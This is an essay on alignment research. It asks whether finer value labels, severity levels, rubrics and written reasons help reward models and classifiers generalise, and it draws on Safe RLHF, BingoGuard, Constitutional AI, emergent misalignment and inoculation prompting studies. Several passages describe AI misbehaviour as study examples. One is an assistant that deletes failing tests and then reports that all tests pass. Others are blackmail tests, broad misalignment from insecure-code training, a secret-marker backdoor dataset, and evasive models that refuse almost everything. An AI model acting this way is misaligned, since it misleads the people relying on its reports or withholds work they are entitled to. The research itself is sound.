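The two versions give the same total reward, apart from a constant. If toxicity rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first sentence, to 0.6 after the second, and stays there after the third, the three sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0. They add up to −0.6, and the single reward is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Only the sentence rewards show that the second sentence added most of the toxicity.

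Average toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward for the whole text, and 0.081 after training with a reward for each sentence. These averages use the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt. Perspective supplied both the reward and the test score, so some of the gain may be specific to that classifier. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training prompts.

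In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues labelled the kind of fault as well as its place. A model answered factual questions from supplied passages, and annotators marked three kinds of fault:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, in parts of sentences;
- false or unverifiable claims, in whole sentences;
- missing information, in the answer as a whole.

Each kind of fault had its own reward model, and training used a weighted sum of their scores. For comparison, the same annotators ranked whole answers by overall quality, and a single reward model learned from those rankings. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question.

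Finer labels reduced all three kinds of fault. For instance, annotators found the resulting answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. The effect on overall quality, the coarse outcome here, was less clear. On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the answers from the model trained on finer labels 61 times (30.5%) and the other answers 49 times (24.5%), with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The test questions were new but came from the same dataset, and annotators looked for the same three kinds of fault.

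### Scoring helpfulness and harm separately

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to rank replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A refusal to explain how to become a serial killer, for example, ranks low on helpfulness and high on harmlessness. Annotators also checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

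The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings trained a cost model, whose score C is higher for more harmful replies. An extra term in its loss uses the safety labels to push C above zero for unsafe replies and below zero for safe ones. Reinforcement learning then maximises helpfulness while keeping the average cost under a limit. In effect, it maximises

R − λC

and adjusts λ during training. The weight λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once the replies are safe enough.

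Dai and colleagues compared this with ordinary RLHF by asking annotators for one overall preference on the same replies from their first round of training. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but only 61.65% on the overall preference. GPT-4 judged that training on the overall preference made the model noticeably more helpful but reduced harm much less than training on separate labels did.

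Besides the finer rankings, Safe RLHF also differed in having the safe-or-unsafe labels and the adjustable λ. When Dai and colleagues kept both scores but fixed their relative weight, none of the seven weights they tried did as well as the adjustable one. So part of the advantage came from how training combined the scores.

The paper also reports that the share of harmful replies fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. This isn't evidence for finer labels either, because it compares the final model with the one before any of this training, and no model went through three rounds with a single preference label. The test prompts were new, but many covered the same 14 categories of harm that annotators had used in training.

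*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports that training on separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness made models safer than training on single preferences. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will stay within the safety limit.

### Training on severity

Severity labels did little to improve coarse accuracy in the experiment that tested them most directly. In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) defined five severity levels, from 0 (safe) to 4, for each of 11 harmful topics. For privacy invasion, general discussion is level 1, general instructions level 2, detailed instructions level 3 and directly usable instructions level 4. They trained safety classifiers with and without the task of predicting the level. The table shows the classifiers'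 average F1 at separating safe from unsafe replies on three public benchmarks, and the percentage of harmful replies they detected in the paper's own test set.

| Classifier | Test | With severity task | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Public benchmarks | 84.1 | 84.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Own test set | 79.2 | 78.9 |
| Phi-3, 3 billion weights | Public benchmarks | 82.9 | 83.1 |
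| Phi-3, 3 billion weights | Own test set | 76.4 | 76.7 |

Yin and colleagues claim in the abstract that severity levels significantly improve detection, but these figures show almost no effect, as they acknowledge in the body of the paper. The test was weak because only 2,600 of the 54,897 training examples had a severity label. The coarse labels helped more with predicting severity. A classifier trained only on severity had an F1 of 69.3 on that task, compared with 78.4 for one that also learned to tell safe from unsafe.

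Severity levels did help Yin and colleagues find better training examples. They trained language models to write harmful replies at a chosen severity level, then replaced easier replies in the training set with ones that an early classifier had missed. This raised the larger classifier's score from 82.1 to 84.1 on the public benchmarks and from 75.9 to 79.2 on their own test set. A developer could do the same and still train the final classifier on only the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

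Severity labels also helped with testing. The larger classifier caught 79.4% of harmful replies overall, but only 19.3% at level 1, compared with 75.2% at level 2 and over 95% at levels 3 and 4. This looks like hidden stratification, although Yin and colleagues had deliberately left level 1 replies out of the safe-or-unsafe training. The public benchmarks follow different safety policies from the training data, so they test the classifier under somewhat different conditions. But training covered every harm topic, so the results don't measure accuracy on an unseen kind of harm.

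The classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for a severity label. The test set had 279 prompts with several replies of different severity. For 80 of these prompts, the larger classifier's probability of "unsafe" did not rank the replies in order of severity.

### Rewarding a list of criteria

Rubric rewards combine several kinds of finer label. A rubric is a checklist for judging a reply, with items such as "states a safe dose" or "warns about alcohol", and each item can have its own weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. A second model judged replies against these criteria, and its judgements became the reward for training a third.

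One experiment used 3,500 health prompts for training and another 1,000 from the same benchmark for testing. In the rubric versions, the judge saw the checklist but still gave one overall score. Some versions also used a reference answer, either to write the checklist or to help the judge score replies directly.

| Reward | Without reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, no checklist | 23.9% | 31.7% |
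| Overall score, using a checklist | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The checklist added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. The gap between 23.9% and 35.9% overstates its benefit, because only the higher-scoring method had a reference answer. The test also used physician-written checklists, a format that favoured training on checklists. Gunjal and colleagues also found gains on multiple-choice science questions, where that advantage doesn't apply, but they had chosen the training questions to match the test's subjects. Neither test involved a new kind of case.

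Checklists written for each question worked better than one general list, which missed what particular questions required. A fixed set of value labels might have the same weakness, since what counts as a serious omission differs between medical advice and a job reference.

Recent work treats rubrics as most useful where no program can check the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that automatic checking requires a known correct answer, which mathematics and programming problems often have. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one study found that combining checkable rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. These rubrics mostly measure answer quality, so the findings are only indirect evidence about values such as honesty.

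### Splitting "dishonest" into three

Suppose a developer splits "dishonest" into three finer labels: false statement, misleading omission, and false impression. A misleading omission leaves out a fact that the person clearly needs. A response creates a false impression if it leads the person to believe something untrue, even if every sentence is true.

A buyer asks an assistant whether a used car has had any problems. The assistant has a record that the brakes failed last month, but replies, "It passed its inspection in March and has had one careful owner." Both claims are true. Suppose a classifier gives the reply a probability of 0.05 for a false statement, 0.80 for a misleading omission and 0.70 for a false impression.

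Adding these probabilities gives 1.55, which can't be a probability. The labels overlap, so the classifier needs a separate yes-or-no output for each one instead of a softmax across all three. A reply is dishonest if at least one label applies. If the classifier treats the labels as independent for a given reply, the aggregation rule is

P(dishonest) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

For the car reply, this gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.943. The independence assumption matters, because an omission often creates a false impression. If every false impression in such replies came from an omission, the second label would add nothing to the first, and the probability could be as low as about 0.80.

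The fine loss still splits into a coarse loss and a within-class loss. The correct labels for the car reply are no, yes and yes. The classifier gives them a joint probability of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.532, so the fine loss is −ln 0.532 = 0.63. The coarse loss is −ln 0.943 = 0.06. The remaining 0.57 is the within-class loss, which measures how poorly the classifier identifies the reply's particular faults. For an honest reply, all three correct labels are "no", so the fine and coarse losses are equal.

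Finer labels could help here for the same reason breed labels might help with dogs. If 95% of the dishonest replies in training contain a false statement, a classifier trained only on the coarse label can do well by checking each sentence against the facts. It would probably label the car reply honest. A separate label for omissions also trains the classifier to look for what is missing.

A reward model needs a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. One option is the weighted sum that Gunjal and colleagues use for rubrics:

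r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the reply avoids fault j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that fault. With weights of 3, 2 and 2 for false statements, omissions and false impressions, the car reply scores 3/7, or 0.43.

A second reply might admit the brake failure but get the inspection date wrong by one day. If annotators mark it only for a false statement, it scores 4/7, or 0.57, so training would favour it over the first reply. If the weights were 5, 1 and 1, the first reply would score 0.71 and the second 0.29, so training would favour hiding the brake failure. The labels are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of weights determines which reply training favours.

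### Where values differ from dog breeds

The wrong date also shows that a finer value label may not fall entirely within its coarse class. Every poodle is a dog, but many people would call a wrong date a mistake rather than dishonesty. To make "false statement" a true subclass of dishonesty, the developer would have to add a condition, such as that the assistant had the correct date. Annotators can't always check that from the reply.

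Value labels can also belong to more than one broad class. A widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges human values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, instead of separate categories. In the version of Schwartz's list given by *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025), hedonism falls under both openness to change and self-enhancement. A hedonism label therefore doesn't determine which broad value is present.

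Attempts to use this structure in training have had little success. In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) used about 74,000 sentences labelled with 19 values. They counted a broad value as present if any of its narrower values was present, the same kind of rule as in the dishonesty example. To improve detection of the narrow values, they allowed each one only if the classifier had also detected its broad value. This didn't reliably help, because missing the broad value meant missing the narrow one too. Fine-grained training works in the opposite direction, so the study leaves open whether training on the 19 labels would improve detection of the broad values.

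In a later experiment, *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) added a penalty for predicting values far from the correct ones on the circle. Average F1 across the 19 values was 0.2934 without the penalty and 0.2958 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. A circle with the values in random order gave 0.2949, so the theory's ordering contributed no clear gain. The test sentences came from new documents in the same collection, with the same 19 values.

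Annotators also disagree more about values than about animals. Three people who independently labelled severity for BingoGuard scored 0.53 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Safe RLHF, annotators agreed on about two-thirds of the separate comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, that rate would mean each was wrong about a fifth of the time. On CIFAR-10, much less label noise than that cancelled the gain from finer labels.

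The agreement rates in Safe RLHF suggest that more specific questions can reduce this disagreement. Wu and colleagues also found that annotators agreed more about each kind of fault than about which answer was better overall, and attribute this to more concrete definitions. Finer value labels may have this advantage over finer image labels, since most people find "dog" easier to judge than "poodle".

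Values can also conflict, whereas an image's coarse and fine labels do not, since every poodle is a dog. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiment, lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers nearly 50% longer. The share of sentences that the factuality model rated as correct rose from 76% to 86%, but the share of text rated as relevant fell from 64% to 43%. The right weighting depends on what the user wants, so better labels would not reveal it.

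The most basic difference is that no agreed taxonomy determines the coarse class. Yin and colleagues found that adding level 1 replies to the safe-or-unsafe training data improved results on their own test set but worsened them on other benchmarks. They suggest that other policies may treat those replies as safe. If so, the same prediction would be correct under one policy and wrong under another, and a coarse accuracy figure would mean little without the policy used to score it.

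### Labelling the disagreement

One reply to these objections is that disagreement is itself information, which annotators' separate answers can record. If six of ten annotators see a misleading omission, the developer can set the training target, q, to 0.6 instead of rounding it up to 1. The loss for that label becomes

L = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

which is lowest when the classifier's probability p equals q. The classifier then learns to predict how divided people will be, and a divided reply no longer counts as a certain example of either side.

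Recording annotators' disagreement only on the finer labels can hide their agreement on the broad one. Suppose five of ten annotators say a reply is dishonest only because it omits something, and the other five say it is dishonest only because it creates a false impression. Each finer label then gets a target of 0.5. Even if the classifier predicts both targets perfectly, the aggregation rule gives a broad dishonesty score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although all ten annotators called the reply dishonest. Annotators should therefore answer the broad question as well, and the classifier should have a separate output for it.

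Even when labels record disagreement, someone still has to decide whose judgements count. The target of 0.6 describes those ten annotators, and a group from another country or profession might give 0.3. A system that has to either send a reply or block it also needs a threshold. The reply with a target of 0.6 counts as misleading at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Finer labels can make that choice easier to see and change, but they can't determine which threshold is correct.

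## Whether finer value training holds in new kinds of case

Annotators can label only the cases they are given, whether their labels are broad or fine. Suppose a developer trains a coding assistant on honesty labels from ordinary conversations. Later, the assistant deletes three failing tests from a program and reports, "All the tests pass." The sentence is true, but it leads the programmer to believe wrongly that the program works. In the training conversations, nearly every dishonest reply may have contained a false sentence, so "contains a false sentence" and "leads someone to believe something false" applied to nearly the same replies. Only the second description fits the report about the tests, and the training labels don't determine whether that is enough to make the report dishonest.

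### Model splintering

Some alignment researchers call this problem model splintering. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, an online collection of essays, says it happens when features no longer make sense because a system's model of the world has changed. What seemed to be one category turns out to be several, and a rule written for the old category doesn't specify which of them it covers.

AXRP's 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* uses mass as an example. Newton's physics has a single notion of mass. In special relativity, "mass" could mean rest mass, which is the same at every speed, or relativistic mass, which increases with speed. At everyday speeds the two are almost equal, so no everyday measurement could have shown which one people meant.

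Concept extrapolation is the skill of safely extending a concept from the setting that defined it to a more general one. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) argue in *Concept Extrapolation* that AI alignment requires this skill. According to the online collection, training data is always insufficient, so a system has to extrapolate its key concepts whatever its developers do.

Finer labels could help if one of them names the part of the concept that people want to keep. A developer who had labelled false impressions separately would already have a label that fits the deleted tests. If the developer had instead split "dishonest" by subject, into lies about money, health and work, there would be just as many labels, but none would help with the deleted tests.

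There may also be no right answer. *Building AIs that do human like philosophy* expresses doubt that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care a great deal about how an AI system extends those practices.

### Explanations that decide between features

The best experimental evidence for finer supervision comes from Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning to train agents (programs that choose actions) in simulated rooms with four objects each, and rewarded the agent for picking the odd one out.

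In the most relevant experiment, the correct object in training had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by following any one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique feature. The agent's choice therefore showed which feature it had learned to follow.

Some of the agents also had to predict a short written explanation, for instance that a choice was right because the object was the only green one. This prediction was an extra output with its own term in the training loss, and it didn't affect the reward. One group's explanations mentioned only colour, another's only shape, and a third's only texture, while a fourth group had no explanations.

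Agents trained without explanations tended to follow colour, the simplest feature. Agents trained with explanations followed the feature they had learned to explain more than 85% of the time, compared with about 33% for a random choice among the three candidates. So the extra supervision determined how the agents acted where the rewards had not specified which feature to follow.

The agents' choices depended on which feature the explanations named. The level of detail can't account for the different choices, because colour, shape and texture explanations were about equally detailed. In another experiment, Lampinen and colleagues gave agents irrelevant explanations, drawn at random from those that could apply in any room, and these didn't help. Both results are reasons not to expect much from value labels just because there are more of them.

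The evidence is also more about changed conditions than new kinds of case, because the test rearranged familiar features without adding new kinds. The researchers knew in advance which features would stop occurring together, and a program wrote a correct explanation every time. A developer who labels dishonest replies has to guess which features will matter later.

### Specific and general principles

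Developers can also train a model on a very broad principle, and rely on the model to apply it, instead of dividing a value more finely. The argument for this is that a list of specific faults covers only what its writers foresaw. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this approach at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*.

In Constitutional AI, a language model picks the better of two replies according to a written principle. These choices replace human preferences as the training labels for a reward model. Kundu and colleagues used two sets of principles. The specific set targeted five worrying traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation, with four principles for each. The general set had nine principles, all variations on choosing what is best for humanity. They trained two of their reward models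 on the same questions and pairs of replies, so these models differed only in the principles behind the labels.

On nine tests closely related to the five traits, the specific principles did slightly better on average. The general ones came close on several traits but did poorly on a stated desire for self-identity, where they led to the harmless answer only about 60% of the time (guessing gives 50%). On two broader tests, one of ordinary harmlessness and one that also covered helpfulness and honesty, the general principles did better. As larger reward models trained on the five traits got better at recognising them, their accuracy on the harmlessness test fell.

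For the worrying traits, the general principles worked only in the largest models, which had 175 billion weights. Smaller models could still recognise ordinary harm fairly well. The models are several years old, so the threshold may not hold for current ones, but it suggests that how well a broad principle works depends on how much the model has already learned about what the principle means.

This is good evidence that specific principles can leave gaps, but it doesn't test label granularity. Every reward model learned from one judgement per pair of replies, and none had to predict which trait a reply showed. The five traits also cover only a small part of "harmful", leaving out insults, dangerous instructions and much else, whereas breeds cover the whole of "dog". A complete set of finer labels would cover every known harm, though it might still miss new ones.

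Kundu and colleagues also used the reward models to train assistants and measured how those assistants behaved. Crowdworkers found an assistant trained with the general principles and human judgements of helpfulness nearly as harmless as one trained against specific harms. Without the helpfulness data, the assistant became evasive after about 250 steps of training. Both versions avoided taking positions and answered "No" to almost every question about whether they would make a given statement, which made these questions nearly useless for their purpose of revealing a model's attitudes.

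The main objection to a general principle is that the model has to interpret it. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, since the interpretation depends on the model's pretraining data and will vary with culture, language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI constitutions with political ones, adds that a general principle covers more cases but is less transparent, because nobody can easily predict how the model will apply it. Finer labels have an advantage here, because it is much easier for a developer to check whether a classifier recognises misleading omissions than to check what a model has taken "best for humanity" to mean.

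### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a single narrow fault can change its behaviour in seemingly unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on replies containing insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the result as toxic and harmful behaviour on general prompts, a phenomenon known as emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational setting, did not have this effect.

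Even harmless training replies can cause broad misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on unusual tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This produced some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes produced none.

One possible explanation is that a broad change fits the training data more easily than a narrow one. A model could learn "write insecure code, but otherwise behave as before", or something closer to "behave badly". Tan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, suggest that models may generalise broadly because the broad solution is more stable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule on one dataset. They found no strong runs that fitted the training data at least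 as well while keeping the model better behaved elsewhere. This fits the explanation, though the search may have missed narrower solutions.

The spread is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal activity on individual test questions before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how well it would behave on them afterward. So how widely value training generalizes seems to depend partly on how the model already represents the new cases, not only on the labels.

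*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) concludes that emergent misalignment is much more brittle than earlier work implied. Its experiments still produced misalignment from narrow training, and the models seemed to recover almost at once when given a few examples of good behaviour. Much of this apparent recovery was due to a difference in the length of the training replies. Once the lengths matched, further training could push the models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

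Emergent misalignment is a case of value training carrying over to kinds of conduct absent from the training data. It offers little support for finer labels, since none of the experiments trained one model on a broad label and another on narrower ones. In the educational control, a request for flawed code to use in a lesson gives the same kind of code a different meaning, and the model generalises differently.

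### Marking the context of bad examples

Inoculation prompting uses context deliberately. When developers have to train on flawed examples, they add an instruction that asks for the flaw, then remove the instruction when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues illustrated this with answers to mathematics questions, rewritten in capitalized Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new prompts in English but still often used capitals.

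Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction works by making the flawed reply less surprising. For a one-word reply with probability p, the loss is −ln p, and training pushes the word's raw score up in proportion to 1 − p. If a Spanish word has a probability of 0.01 under the usual prompt, the loss is 4.6 and the push is 0.99. If the added instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11 and the push to 0.10. Training then puts much less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

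To see how specific the instruction must be, they tried four additions to the insecure-code data.

| Addition to the training prompts | Did it reduce broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | Yes |
| The model's code often has subtle errors, but it is otherwise helpful and honest | Yes |
| The model writes code for users, and is otherwise helpful and honest | No |
| A meaningless string of characters | No |

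The general and the specific descriptions both worked, so extra detail wasn't necessary. The third addition was about as long and detailed as the second, but it didn't mention the fault and didn't have this effect.

More precise descriptions did help when the fault appeared in only some of the examples. In another dataset, 6,000 samples of insecure code followed prompts with a secret marker, and 6,000 samples of secure code followed prompts without it. The plain "malicious, evil" instruction was much less effective on this dataset than one that described the assistant as evil only when the prompt contained an unusual marker.

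Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found something similar with restaurant reviews in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model to rate reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 2 or less. In the test data, reviews that mentioned the ambience tended to score lower. Adding an instruction during training to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to this misleading pattern. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, did much worse.

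A description of the fault therefore seems to need enough detail to identify the pattern in the data, and further detail may add nothing. This is only indirect evidence about finer labels, because the description is part of the prompt and the model never has to predict which kind of fault a reply contains. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, explanations helped when agents had to predict them but not when agents received them as input, though those agents began with no knowledge of language.

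Inoculation also has limits in new situations. Tan and colleagues found that some later prompts could still bring out the misaligned behaviour without asking for it or having appeared in training. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test of flattery, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given replies, so their results may not hold for reinforcement learning.

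### Training on reasons

A reason identifies the feature that makes an action good or bad in a particular case, while a subtype label does so only roughly. The label "misleading omission" shows a model what kind of fault the car seller's assistant committed. The reason "the buyer asked about problems and now believes there were none" describes a feature that this case shares with the case of the programmer and the deleted tests.

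Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* suggests that reasons can help a model's values carry over to new kinds of case. Training on prompts very similar to a test in which models can resort to blackmail significantly reduced the blackmail rate, but did not improve results on a held-out assessment of alignment. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles and character Anthropic wants its models to have, did improve alignment, as did training on fictional stories about admirable AI systems, even though both kinds of text were very unlike the tests.

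Demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough. The most effective training taught the model to explain why some actions were better than others, or gave richer descriptions of its overall character. Anthropic connects this with a hypothesis from its earlier discussion of the constitution. It also warns that training close to a test is risky, and says in a related post that this makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

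In another experiment, Anthropic trained two models on documents about the values they should hold, then fine-tuned both on identical examples of preferences between cheeses. One model's documents based those preferences on affordability, and the other's on support for America. Each model then generalised in line with the value in its own documents. This is much like Lampinen and colleagues' result, but in language models and with values instead of colours and shapes.

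These results are the most direct evidence that the content of supervision can affect how values extend to new cases. But Anthropic published all of them, and the comparisons are loosely controlled. Stories and descriptions of character differ from demonstrations in length, style and subject as well as in the reasons they contain. The cheese experiment controls the examples much better, but it compares one reason with another, not reasons with finer labels.

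Reasons may also help with conflicts between values, because they can explain which value mattered more and why. Labels that only list the values present would leave such conflicts open. Finer values also create more conflicts. Anthropic has a list of 3,307 fine-grained values that Claude models express in use, far more than a typical specification distinguishes. These form about 5.5 million pairs, too many for anyone to write a rule for each. When a specification gives no clear guidance on a conflict, the training signal can become mixed, and Anthropic found that models then resolved many of the conflicts in different ways.

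### A direct test on kinds of dishonesty

None of these experiments trains models on broad and finer value labels for the same replies and then tests them on kinds of case left out of training. Such an experiment could focus on dishonesty and follow the design used for unseen image subclasses.

Researchers might begin with twelve kinds of dishonesty, including false statements, misleading omissions, invented sources, exaggerated certainty, hidden conflicts of interest and false claims to have finished a task. For each kind, they would write 1,000 situations with an honest and a dishonest reply to each. The two replies should be equally long and polite, because surface differences can easily distort the results, as reply length did in *An Emergent Mirage*.

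Each round would use eight kinds for training, one for choosing the settings and three for the final test, so four rounds would put every kind in the final test once. Because kinds of dishonesty overlap, annotators would have to mark every fault in every reply. If misleading omissions are in the final test, the reply about the used car must be left out of the training set, even if it also counts as a false impression. Otherwise the model would train on a kind of dishonesty that is supposed to be new to it in the test.

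Every model would read the same replies and first judge each one "honest" or "dishonest". The models would differ only in what they learned to write after that verdict. The table shows these differences for the car reply.

| Training condition | What follows the verdict "dishonest" |
|---|---|
| One label | Nothing |
| Subtype labels | "False impression" |
| Reasons | "The buyer asked about problems and now believes there were none" |
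| Random subtypes | The subtype of another dishonest reply |
| Swapped reasons | The reason for another dishonest reply |

The table assumes a round whose final test has no omissions and in which annotators have marked only a false impression. The last two conditions, random subtypes and swapped reasons, test whether the content of the subtypes and reasons matters. Swapped reasons are needed as well because a reason is much longer than a label, and learning to write any fluent sentence about honesty might change the model.

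The length of the reasons could also give them too much weight in training. One solution is to average the loss over the n words that follow the verdict:

L = −ln p(verdict) − (λ/n) Σ_i ln p(word i)

A thirty-word reason then counts about as much as a two-word label, and λ sets how much either counts relative to the verdict. In the one-label condition, only the first term remains. Researchers should tune λ separately for each condition, using the kind of case set aside for tuning.

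The score should depend on the verdict alone. Combining subtype probabilities would be risky both for new kinds of dishonesty, which have no subtype of their own, and for honest replies. If a classifier had a yes-or-no output for each of the eight training kinds and gave each a probability of 0.1 on an honest reply, the rule from the previous section would yield 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, and the reply would count as dishonest.

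Reasons take longer to write than labels, so they cost more for the same number of replies. If a label takes ten seconds and a reason takes a minute, the same budget would buy labels for six times as many replies. A further comparison should train the one-label model on those extra replies, to see whether reasons are worth the money.

### Measuring conduct as well as classification

A model may correctly classify the report about the deleted tests as dishonest and still write one like it. To measure behavior, researchers could use each classifier's output as part of the reward for training an assistant, keeping the rest of the reward, for helpfulness, the same in every condition. The training tasks would give the assistant opportunities for only the eight familiar kinds of dishonesty.

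The researchers would then put the assistant in situations where a held-out kind of dishonesty would help it succeed. A coding assistant, for example, might have to make every test pass within a time limit, when one test can't pass without a change the assistant isn't allowed to make. The program's records would show whether the assistant deleted the test, and the assistant's report would show whether it told the programmer. People who don't know how each assistant was trained should judge the reports, because a classifier from the experiment might miss the same kinds of dishonesty as the assistant it helped to train.

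Evaluations should count refusals separately, because an assistant that declines every task never deceives anyone. Training can lead in that direction, as Kundu and colleagues' evasive model shows. Suppose one assistant is deceptive in 10% of cases and refuses in 5%, while another is deceptive in 6% and refuses in 40%. The second is deceptive less often, but it reports honestly and completes the task as far as possible in only 54% of cases, compared with 85% for the first.

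Twelve kinds of case may also be too few, for the same reason that the image test needs many held-out subclasses. If the advantage of subtype labels over one label varies between kinds with a standard deviation of 8 points, the average over twelve kinds has a standard error of 2.3 points, so a real gain of 3 points could be mistaken for chance. With 28 kinds, the standard error would be about 1.5 points, just small enough to detect that gain.

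The results would support the original idea if training on subtype labels beat both training on a single label and training on random subtypes. The advantage would have to appear on the held-out kinds of case, be larger than the advantage on familiar kinds predicts, and show up in conduct as well as classification. If only training on the true reasons met these conditions, developers would do better to record why a reply is dishonest than to sort it into a type. A gain in classification alone could still improve a safety filter, but it would be weak evidence that the assistant had become more honest.

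The test needs held-out cases on which people agree. Annotators who haven't seen the subtype labels should judge each case, and the main score should include only those with a clear majority, perhaps nine out of ten. The divided cases are worth reporting separately, by comparing the model's probability of "dishonest" with the share of annotators who chose that label. A difference between two models on these cases may show that they extend the concept differently, but not that either is wrong.

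Pretraining creates the same difficulty as in the image test, because a language model has almost certainly read about every familiar kind of dishonesty. Researchers could add kinds that depend on an invented convention. For example, the prompt might describe a company whose reports show a figure in green only if somebody has checked it. An assistant that prints an unchecked figure in green would mislead its reader without writing anything false, and no text from before the experiment would have labelled that as dishonest.
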